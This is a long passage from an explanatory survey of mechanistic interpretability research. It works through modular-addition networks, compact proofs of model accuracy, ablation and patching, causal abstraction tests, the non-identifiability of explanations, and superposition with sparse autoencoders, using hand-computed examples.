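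Erasmus and colleagues find it compelling that such problems have other solutions, but deny that this is a reason to stop trying to define interpretability. Beisbart and Räz think Krishnan draws her conclusion too quickly. Understanding may be valuable in itself, and even if it isn't, it may be useful for nearly every purpose, as money is. People save money partly because they don't know what they will need, and understanding a network could be valuable for the same reason. An auditor who compares refusals, for example, can find only the kinds of discrimination someone thought to look for.

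The comparison with money works only if the understanding can be gained with reasonable effort. Comparing the lender's system's refusals takes little effort and answers the question directly, so an auditor who already knows which groups to compare has little reason to wait for a mechanistic explanation.

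## Small networks explained in full, 2022 to 2024

The curve detectors are a small part of a large network. Researchers who wanted to explain a whole network turned to very small networks that do arithmetic. The best-known explanation of this kind, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), describes its network's algorithm as fully reverse-engineered.

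### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. (Hours on a clock are added modulo 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.) The network was a transformer, the type behind current language models, with only one layer, made up of four attention heads followed by 512 neurons. It took in two numbers from 0 to 112, computed a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and gave the answer with the highest score. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing.

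The network soon answered every training example correctly but did badly on the test pairs, so it had only memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late generalisation "grokking".

The network represents each input number as an embedding, a list of 128 numbers learned in training. Nanda and colleagues broke the embeddings down into sine and cosine waves and found only six sizeable frequencies. The later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wave of frequency k goes through k full cycles as the input runs from 0 to 113. The sine and cosine of an angle give a point on a circle, so the network in effect arranges the numbers around a circle and can add two numbers by adding their angles. Because a full turn leads back to the same point, adding the angles also takes the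 remainder.

Let w = 2πk ÷ 113. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network combines the waves for the inputs a and b using two school identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)

It then scores each possible answer c:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b)) × cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) × sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer scores highest.

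The method is easy to follow by hand with modulus 5, inputs 3 and 4, and one wave of frequency 1. Each step around the circle is then a fifth of a turn, or 72 degrees. The number 3 is at 216 degrees, with cosine −0.809 and sine −0.588, and 4 is at 288 degrees, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. The identities give:

cosine of the sum = (−0.809 × 0.309) − (−0.588 × −0.951) = −0.809

sine of the sum = (−0.588 × 0.309) + (−0.809 × −0.951) = 0.588

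This is the point at 144 degrees, where the number 2 is. The scores are:

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The answer is 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5.

With modulus 113, a single frequency would barely separate the correct answer, which scores 1, from the best wrong answer, which scores 0.998. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap. For example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, that wrong answer totals about 1.4, while the correct answer totals 5.

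### The evidence and the gap

A weighted sum of five such cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network and measured its loss:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the activations of the 433 neurons with the formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
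| Keep only the five key frequencies in the scores | 0.72 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the sines and cosines that the output weights read from the neurons | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those sines and cosines | 5.27 |

The last figure is worse than the loss of about 4.73 that random guessing would give. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also made performance much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

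Two of these changes improved the network, so the five-frequency formula does not exactly describe what it computes. What the formula leaves out seems to be noise. The network answers almost perfectly with or without this noise, so under Craver and Kaplan's standard, an explanation of why the network gave one answer rather than another can omit it.

This account meets most of the five requirements for a complete mechanistic explanation unusually well. The phenomenon is exact, the irrelevant frequencies are known, and the interventions had the predicted effects. Waves spread over many neurons may seem strange components, but the same five frequencies appear in the embeddings, the neurons and the output weights. The account fails the requirement that rules out gaps. The neurons receive information about a and b and produce waves for a + b, but Yip, Agrawal and colleagues pointed out in *Modular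 addition without black-boxes* (2024) that nobody had explained how. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) found that the account satisfies a set of formal axioms, but that simple versions of the test did not fully capture the network's behaviour.

Knowing the finished mechanism also helped to explain how it arose. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at earlier stages of training with only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 the circuit for adding formed gradually, though test results hardly changed. The memorised solution then faded, and test accuracy jumped. The likely cause is weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks all weights, because the adding circuit works with smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or a similar rule, the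 networks never generalised in this way. In this case the researchers needed the constitutive explanation of how the network works before they could explain how it learned, the reverse of the order Lillicrap and Kording had advised. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls grokking the controlled setting in which researchers have most completely demonstrated this use of a mechanism.

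### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks may add correctly by a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention heads, like those in Nanda's network, while others had heads fixed to give every input equal weight. Both kinds learned to add perfectly. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks with fixed attention used a different method from the one Nanda had described. They called Nanda's method the Clock and the other the Pizza.

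Both methods place the numbers on a circle. The Clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplication, while the Pizza finds the point halfway between the two numbers. With modulus 5, three pairs have the sum 2: 1 and 1, 3 and 4, and 0 and 2. Their halfway points all lie on one line through the centre of the circle, at distances of 1, 0.81 and 0.31 from it. Each other sum has its own line, so the network can identify the sum from the line, or from the thin pizza slices around it. The score is:

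score(c) = |cos(w(a − b) ÷ 2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The correct answer scores 0.81 for 3 + 4 but only 0.31 for 0 + 2, whereas under the Clock it scores 1 for both.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. The score of the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between the inputs in a typical network with fixed attention, but not in one with ordinary attention. When they reduced the first network to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. The Pizza method is weak when two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. Using several circles compensated for this weakness. The network answered 32.8% of the pairs correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three.

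Many networks seemed to use neither method. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, and Zhong and colleagues left the others for later study.

The two handmade "exclusive or" networks showed that a rule does not determine a mechanism. Zhong's results suggest that ordinary training also produces different mechanisms for the same rule, and that a small change in design can decide which. The explanation "it adds modulo 59" would be true of all of Zhong's networks, whatever their mechanism. Detailed output scores can also mislead. Yip and colleagues found that the Clock formula fit the overall scores of a Pizza network better than the Pizza formula did, accounting for 98% of the variation compared with 86%. Weaker waves at twice the main frequencies filled in the cases where the Pizza does badly, which the researchers discovered only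 when they separated the contributions inside the network.

Later work disputes that the Clock and the Pizza are two separate mechanisms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that both are versions of a single, more abstract method. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the combination of frequencies singles out one. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then re-examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found the halfway points of the Pizza in both. Among hundreds of newly trained networks, those with fixed attention were almost indistinguishable from those with ordinary attention. The team concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

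If so, the two algorithms in Zhong's best-known example are really one. The dispute concerns only the step between the waves and the final scoring that Nanda and colleagues described, where their account had a gap. The warning about tasks still holds, because researchers had to examine the networks' interiors to show that they were alike. A third design, which receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, arranged its inputs in a doughnut shape rather than a disc. Whether that makes it a different mechanism depends on how detailed the description is.

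### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed testing an explanation more strictly by using it to prove that a network answers at least a certain share of all inputs correctly. Running the network on every input would prove this without any understanding of how it works, but the proof would be very long. Someone who knows how the network works can cover many inputs with one argument. Better understanding should therefore give a shorter proof, and a more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound, meaning a guaranteed minimum closer to the true accuracy.

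"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" (2024) studies 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no layer of neurons, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers are 20 and 21 and the other two are much smaller, 21 gets about 77% of the attention and 20 gets nearly all the rest.

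Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of proof. Each consists of a program that calculates a bound from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that the bound can never exceed the true accuracy. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. Four of them show the trade-off:

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
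|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify how the head compares numbers | 2 million | 31.6% |

The second proof works because a network of this design that is correct on the relevant simpler inputs must also be correct on the more varied ones. It uses a little knowledge of the network and avoids more than 99.999% of the computation. The third proof relies on the finding that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size.

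The guarantees weaken because a proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation omits. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter for networks that matched the simplified description of attention more closely. A poor bound can therefore show that a plausible-sounding explanation is unfaithful.

The main obstacle is that small errors add up. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 effects of size 1, each as likely to be positive as negative. Their sum will typically be about 10, but a proof that uses only their sizes must allow for 100. In Gross's networks, the attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. Simplifying each table separately caused little actual error, but the worst case was orders of magnitude larger and made the bound worthless. To do better, a prover would have to know why the errors cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspected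 that there is often no short reason. They suggested that researchers might settle for arguments about typical errors, which would give up the guarantee but may be the only option for larger networks.

Compact proofs fit the requirement to include all and only the relevant factors well, because leaving out a relevant factor weakens the bound and including an irrelevant one lengthens the proof. They also go further than the simulations Baetu proposed for finding gaps in an explanation. In Gross's networks, for example, the researchers could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, apparently because they did not know how the head copies. But a bound on accuracy does not show what would happen if someone changed a part, and any way of dividing up the network is acceptable if it gives a good bound. The proofs are therefore weaker evidence that the parts are real.

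### Extending the proofs

Yip and colleagues applied the method to the neurons that Nanda had left unexplained, though in networks with fixed attention. Each neuron responds most strongly at a certain angle φ, and its output weights peak at twice that angle. Together the neurons approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b) ÷ 2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ × cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full circle of angles. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, and the total approximates the score that the network needs. In the network they studied most closely, the error was 3 to 5%. They could prove only that it was below 48 to 70%, depending on the frequency, but they did so without running every input. This explanation fills most of the gap in the account of modular addition. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right that the two kinds of network are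 nearly the same, the explanation probably applies to Nanda's network as well.

Proofs can also help to decide between rival explanations. Two teams had given different accounts of networks that combine rearrangements of five objects, such as swapping the first two and then reversing the order. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 such networks and tried to turn one of these accounts into a proof of the networks' accuracy, but it could not guarantee accuracy above zero for any of them. Their own account, which combined elements of both, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. Many of the networks that fell short turned out to work differently from the explanation.

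Wu and colleagues also repeated the earlier team's supporting interventions on a network for which that team's account could not be true, and the results again seemed to support the account. Passing a few interventions is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. A failed proof doesn't conclusively refute an explanation either, because the explanation may be partly right and the proof clumsy.

Researchers have applied the method of waves to other tasks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies a transformer that multiplies modulo a prime number, a task for which earlier researchers had found no small set of frequencies. It uses waves over discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 5, for example, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so their product is 2³⁺² = 32, which leaves the remainder 2. The terms in which researchers describe a network can affect whether it seems to have simple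 parts.

Guarantees for larger networks remain limited. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits in image-recognition networks that provably agree with the full network, but only across a specified region of inputs. People have had to write each compact proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how a proof could instead, in principle, be built from the features that a second network, called a crosscoder, finds across all layers of the first. In a language model with about 33 million weights that writes simple stories, this gave meaningful bounds for single layers of neurons, but the errors for the whole model were too large to guarantee anything.

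## Tests of whether a causal explanation is right, 2021 to 2026

Researchers cannot yet produce compact proofs for whole language models, so they mostly test explanations of these models by experiment. They change something inside the model and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

### Ablation and patching

Ablation removes the contribution of one part, to see how much worse the network does without it. It is an intervention in Woodward's sense, because the researcher sets the part's activation and so cuts it off from its usual causes. But a neuron always has some activation, so "removing" it means choosing a replacement, and the choice can change the result. In the two-input network that computes "exclusive or", h2 is 0 for the input (1,0) and the output is 1. There are three common ways to ablate h2:

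- *Zero ablation* sets h2 to 0. The output stays at 1.
- *Mean ablation* sets h2 to its average over the four inputs, which is 0.25. The output falls to 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.
- *Resampling* copies h2 from a randomly chosen input. Three of the four inputs give 0 and leave the output at 1, while (1,1) gives 1 and makes the output 1 − 2 × 1 = −1.

*Causal Scrubbing*, posted in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, favours resampling. A researcher who calls a part unimportant usually means that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network could do without it. Resampling tests this claim because it keeps the part within its usual range but breaks its connection to the current input. Mean ablation can put a network into a state that never otherwise occurs, such as an h2 of 0.25.

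Activation patching also copies an activation from another run, but the researcher chooses that run's input. If a model gives different answers to two sentences, and copying one head's activation from the first run into the second makes the model give the first answer, that head carries information that distinguishes the sentences. Path patching restricts the change to one route through the network, which separates a head's direct effect on the output from its effect via other heads.

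### A circuit for completing names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to explain how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, finishes a sentence like "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", which a person could find by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice and giving the one left.

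The model has 144 attention heads, and Wang and colleagues worked backwards from its output. They replaced each head's activation with the one it had when the sentence contained three unrelated names, and let the change reach the output only directly. Three heads in the last layers stood out as raising the score of "Mary". The researchers then looked for the heads that influenced those three, and for the heads that influenced these in turn. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups:

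| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Link the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repetition, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
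| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers stop working |

Wang and colleagues measured performance by subtracting the wrong name's score from the right name's. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. The researchers then judged the circuit by three criteria.

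*Faithfulness* requires the circuit to do the task about as well as the whole model. This is narrower than the usual meaning of the word because it compares only outputs. With every head outside the circuit held at its average, the circuit's difference was 3.10, or 87% of the whole model's.

*Completeness* requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses for the task. Faithfulness can't establish this, because if two separate groups of heads can each do the job, a circuit containing only one of them is still perfectly faithful. The but-for test fails for the same reason when two fires reach a house together. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the model, and checked that the two still performed alike. They did when heads were removed at random or a whole group at a time, with only small differences. But a search for the most damaging sets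 of heads to remove found some that made the circuit's and the model's scores differ by up to 3.09, compared with the intact model's score of 3.56.

*Minimality* requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, Wang and colleagues found a situation in which removing it changed the score by at least 1% of the model's score.

The circuit therefore explains the model's normal behaviour on these sentences well, but it doesn't fully explain what the model can fall back on. The backup heads had surprised the researchers, who saw the score drop by only 5% when they removed all three name movers. An explanation can also be worse despite a higher faithfulness score. The researchers tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads, and its score was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, but random removals easily showed that it was incomplete.

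Wang and colleagues used their knowledge of the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" as well should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. An extra sentence about John did not have this effect. The researchers conceded that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

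Other tests have been less favourable to circuits in general. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal statistical tests to published circuits. In two of the circuits, researchers could remove 20% of the connections with little effect on how well the circuit matched the model. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

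### Finding a part and knowing what it does

A more basic criticism is that ablation and patching show where something happens but not what happens there. Someone who learns that a model fails without a certain head has found a part that matters but could still be wrong about its role, as Buchner was about zymase. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey, criticizes researchers in this field for evaluating their findings mostly by ad hoc methods and often not defining their causal units.

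Wang and colleagues did try to establish what their heads do. The S-inhibition heads could have been passing on the repeated name itself ("avoid John") or its position ("avoid the second name"). To separate these, the researchers took the heads' activations from altered sentences:

| Information from the S-inhibition heads | Score difference |
|---|---|
| Original name, original position | 3.55 |
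| Random name, original position | 2.45 |
| Original name, wrong position | −0.99 |
| Wrong name, wrong position | −3.16 |

A negative difference means that the model prefers the wrong name. Both kinds of information matter, but position matters more. This is evidence about function that simple ablation could not have supplied. The account still has gaps of the same kind. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads here produce a signal about position instead of their usual prediction of the next word. They also did not explain the layers of neurons, although the model can't do the task if every such layer after the first is removed.

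### Interchange tests

One way to test a claim about function is to write down the algorithm that the network supposedly follows and check whether both respond alike to the same change. For the two-input network, consider two hypotheses:

- *OR minus AND.* h1 represents whether at least one input is on, h2 represents whether both are on, and the output is the first minus the second.
- *Count minus twice AND.* h1 represents how many inputs are on, h2 again represents whether both are on, and the output is the count minus twice h2.

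Both hypotheses fit all four cases. For (1,1), for example, the first gives 1 − 1 = 0 and the second gives 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. If we run the network on (1,0) but copy h1 from its run on (1,1), h1 becomes 2 while h2 stays at 0, so the network outputs 2 − 2 × 0 = 2. Under the first hypothesis, the copied value means only "at least one input is on", which was already true, so the output should still be 1. Under the second, the count has risen from 1 to 2, so the output should be 2. The actual output is 2, so the first hypothesis is wrong.

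Researchers call this an interchange intervention. There are 16 ways to pair an input with the input that h1 is copied from, including pairing an input with itself. "Count minus twice AND" predicts the output correctly in all 16, and "OR minus AND" in 10. The proportion of correct predictions, here 100% and 62.5%, is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Atticus Geiger and others developed the theory behind this test, known as causal abstraction, from 2020 onwards. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use it to define when a simple algorithm is a faithful account of a network. Let L be the network, H the algorithm and i an intervention on the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that has a counterpart in the algorithm:

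τ(result of L under i) = result of H under ω(i)

Here τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω does the same for interventions. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. In the example, i sets h1 to 2, ω(i) sets the count to 2, and both sides output 2.

Whether the condition holds depends on how finely τ describes the output. Copying activations can put the two hidden neurons into six combinations:

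| h1 | h2 | Output of the network | Output according to "OR minus AND" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers disagree in three rows. But suppose the user sees only "yes" when the network's output is above one half and "no" otherwise. The two columns then agree in every row, and the rejected hypothesis passes every interchange test. It is now a true but coarser description that treats counts of 1 and 2 as the same. Geiger and colleagues allow such merging, and sometimes it improves the explanation. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, for instance, "it pecked because the target was red" is a better explanation than "because the target was crimson". The test's result depends on which output is being explained, which is another reason to state the phenomenon precisely before testing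 an explanation of it.

In larger networks a variable is often spread over several neurons. Suppose one neuron holds x1 + x2 and another holds x1 − x2. Neither neuron alone represents x1, but half their sum does. A researcher can translate the two activations into x1 and x2, copy in a new x1, and translate back. In practice researchers train a program to find the translation, called an alignment map, but they still have to supply the algorithm being tested. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the network's actual structure.

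Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced, makes every replacement that a hypothesis permits, all in the same run. The hypothesis "OR minus AND" implies that h1 means the same for (1,0) and (1,1), so the test may exchange the two values, which changes the output. "Count minus twice AND" permits only exchanges that leave the output unchanged. On a small model that checks whether brackets balance, a hypothesis about three attention heads preserved 84 to 88% of performance when it specified part of what the heads respond to, but 72% when it specified all of it. On another small model, the standard account of induction heads preserved 35%, and allowing information to flow by further routes raised this to 86%. The method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and a hypothesis can score too well if it ignores parts of the model that work against the right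 answer. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later called the results for the GPT-2 name circuit mediocre. Shlegeris wrote of very faithful explanations of models beyond toy size that "no such explanation has ever been produced", and recommended judging research on models' internals by whether it helps with practical tasks.

### Many explanations that pass

The tests also have a problem with explanations that succeed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many different explanations of one network can pass. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is small enough for a computer to try nearly everything. They followed two strategies:

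1. *Find the circuit first.* They tested every subset of the network's neurons and connections, and 85 of them computed "exclusive or" perfectly without the rest. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate such as AND or OR. On average, each circuit had 535.8 readings consistent with its activations, which makes 45,543 explanations.
2. *Start with the algorithm.* They took just two algorithms for "exclusive or" and searched for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They found 159 places for these algorithms in the network that passed every interchange test, including some for each algorithm.

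In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data could in principle determine its value. By analogy, these explanations are not identifiable. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not make the explanation unique.

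These figures are alarming, but some are stronger evidence than others. The first strategy tested only whether a circuit could do the job alone and whether an interpretation fitted its activations. A redundant circuit that the network hardly uses could pass, though Wang's completeness test might exclude it. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms, which would include "OR minus AND" and "count minus twice AND" even where the first is a less detailed version of the second. The 159 results are harder to dismiss because they passed the causal test that researchers use in practice.

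Méloux and colleagues consider several responses. Someone who wants only to predict or control a network may not care that other explanations would work equally well, but finding the true mechanism requires stricter tests, such as having to justify each part the explanation omits. Choosing the simplest explanation would not be enough, because many in their experiments were equally simple, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an explanation that describes an entirely different algorithm.

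They also left open whether large models have the same problem. Results from 2026 suggest that they do, though perhaps in a milder form. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied language models with up to 1.4 billion weights and found circuits that differ in structure but are interchangeable in function. This suggests that a search for circuits finds one of many equivalent versions, and that two different circuits may reflect the same mechanism. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. If that holds more widely, explanations may be least reliable for borderline decisions, which people are most likely to contest.

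Networks that behave identically can also differ in how many parts they need. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes 30 perfectly accurate networks trained to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. At one threshold for passing an interchange test, the circuit had two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

### When the translation does the work

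*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if researchers may use any alignment map, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. An interchange test that allows any map therefore can't reject any algorithm for the task.

The main assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer. Each layer's activations then determine the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can assign them whatever value the algorithm would compute for that input. The proof also assumes that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that produces it. The map can therefore translate any combination of the algorithm's values back into an activation that gives the answer the algorithm requires. The theorem doesn't apply to the two-input network because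 (0,1) and (1,0) produce identical activations in its hidden layer, so no map can recover from h1 and h2 which input was on. Large networks usually preserve much more information about their inputs.

Sutter and colleagues then showed that such maps can be learned in practice. Using the same kind of sentence as Wang, they tested a hypothesis about whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible map, the hypothesis reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. On a small untrained network for a different task, accuracy could exceed 80%. When they allowed only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not bend them, the results followed the real models' ability much more closely.

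Restricting researchers to linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some of it in other ways. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a simple map may miss a real variable, while a complex one may appear to find a variable that isn't there. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that even some linear maps combine causally unrelated features that together imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. More expressive maps made this more likely, and in one test they let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

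The best reply comes from a further experiment by Sutter and colleagues, in which a map trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with another set. They describe the map in their proof as a form of "extreme overfitting", since constructing it requires every input in advance. A map that still works for names absent from its training data is much better evidence that the variable is real. The test sentences have to differ enough from the training sentences, however, because the maps did generalise to new sentences that used the same names.

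*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the theorem as a stronger version of an old problem in the philosophy of computing. Philosophers such as Hilary Putnam had argued that even a rock carries out any computation if the labels can be chosen freely enough. Others had hoped to avoid this conclusion by requiring the labels to fit causes and counterfactuals, but the theorem shows that these requirements alone are not enough. The theorem doesn't undermine every interchange test. The test that rejected "OR minus AND" used h1 and h2 as they stood, and Wang and colleagues patched attention heads whose boundaries the model's design had fixed, so neither test had a trained map that could supply the missing structure.

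### Dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found activity that seemed to respond to the pictures. Such an analysis tests thousands of small regions, and at the usual 5% threshold about 50 in every 1,000 will appear active by chance. Researchers therefore have to correct for the number of tests.

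Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collected similar false findings about neural networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. In their own example, they replaced the weights of BERT, an earlier language model, with random numbers, then fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe (a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations) did better than guessing. Other researchers had applied maps of important pixels, automatic searches for features, and causal abstraction to random networks and obtained plausible results.

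Their first proposed remedy is to repeat each analysis on a network of the same design with random weights. A finding about the trained network counts only if it is clearly stronger than the result from the random one. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. It would also have shown that the perfect scores Sutter and colleagues obtained with flexible maps were misleading. Unlike the dead fish, the random network does respond to the words it receives, so a probe may be detecting real information about the review. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network has learned to compute or use that information.

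Méloux and his co-authors call this check "a very low bar" because it can't help researchers choose among thousands of explanations of a trained network. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Before starting, a researcher would specify which causal questions the explanation must answer, what forms it may take and how to measure its errors. The researcher would report the result with a range of uncertainty, as in a clinical trial. If many explanations answer the questions equally well, the range is wide, and the researcher has to ask questions that better distinguish among them or allow fewer kinds of explanation.

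This would make claims about circuits easier to compare, and it fits Craver and Kaplan's view that the facts determine the answer once people have chosen the question. But some cases shouldn't be described as uncertain. If a model has two routes to an answer and either is enough, a search may return one route in one run and the other in the next. Reporting a 50% chance of each would be a mistake, because the model has both and a complete explanation has to include them.

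## Large language models, 2022 to 2026

The circuit that completes names in GPT-2 small consists of attention heads, and the model's design sets the boundaries between them. In the layers of neurons, researchers first have to decide what counts as a part, and they still disagree about how.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Single neurons are the obvious candidate for a unit of explanation, but many respond to seemingly unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, so we can't tell from its activity alone whether the network had detected a cat or a car.

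The leading explanation has been superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic worked out in 2022 in *Toy Models of Superposition*. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern of activation across several neurons and letting the patterns overlap. Suppose that a network has to represent three features with two neurons whose activations can be negative. It could use these patterns:

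| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later neuron can check for a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's pattern, adding the results and applying ReLU. If only A is present, the activations are 1 and 0. The check for A gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, while the checks for B and C give −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The network therefore detects A correctly, even though neuron 1 responds to all three features.

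If A and B are both present, their patterns add up to 0.5 on one neuron and 0.87 on the other, and the checks for A and B give only about 0.5 each. If all three features are present, the patterns cancel and both neurons are at 0. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. A language model plausibly meets this condition, since a given sentence involves hardly any of the things the model has learned about.

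*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because they can arise in other ways. For example, if one neuron holds x1 + x2 and another holds x1 − x2, both respond to both inputs, but the two neurons together represent only two features.

### Sparse autoencoders

If networks do use superposition, researchers have to separate the overlapping patterns before they can study what the features do. Since 2023 their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from the list:

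features = ReLU(encoder weights × activations + bias)

rebuilt activations = decoder weights × features

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = (activations − rebuilt activations)² + λ × (sum of the features)

The first term falls as the rebuilt activations get closer to the originals, and the second falls as fewer features are active. Researchers choose λ to balance the two. In the example above, an autoencoder with three features could learn the three patterns and turn the activations 1 and 0 back into "A alone". Researchers then label each feature by reading texts that activate it.

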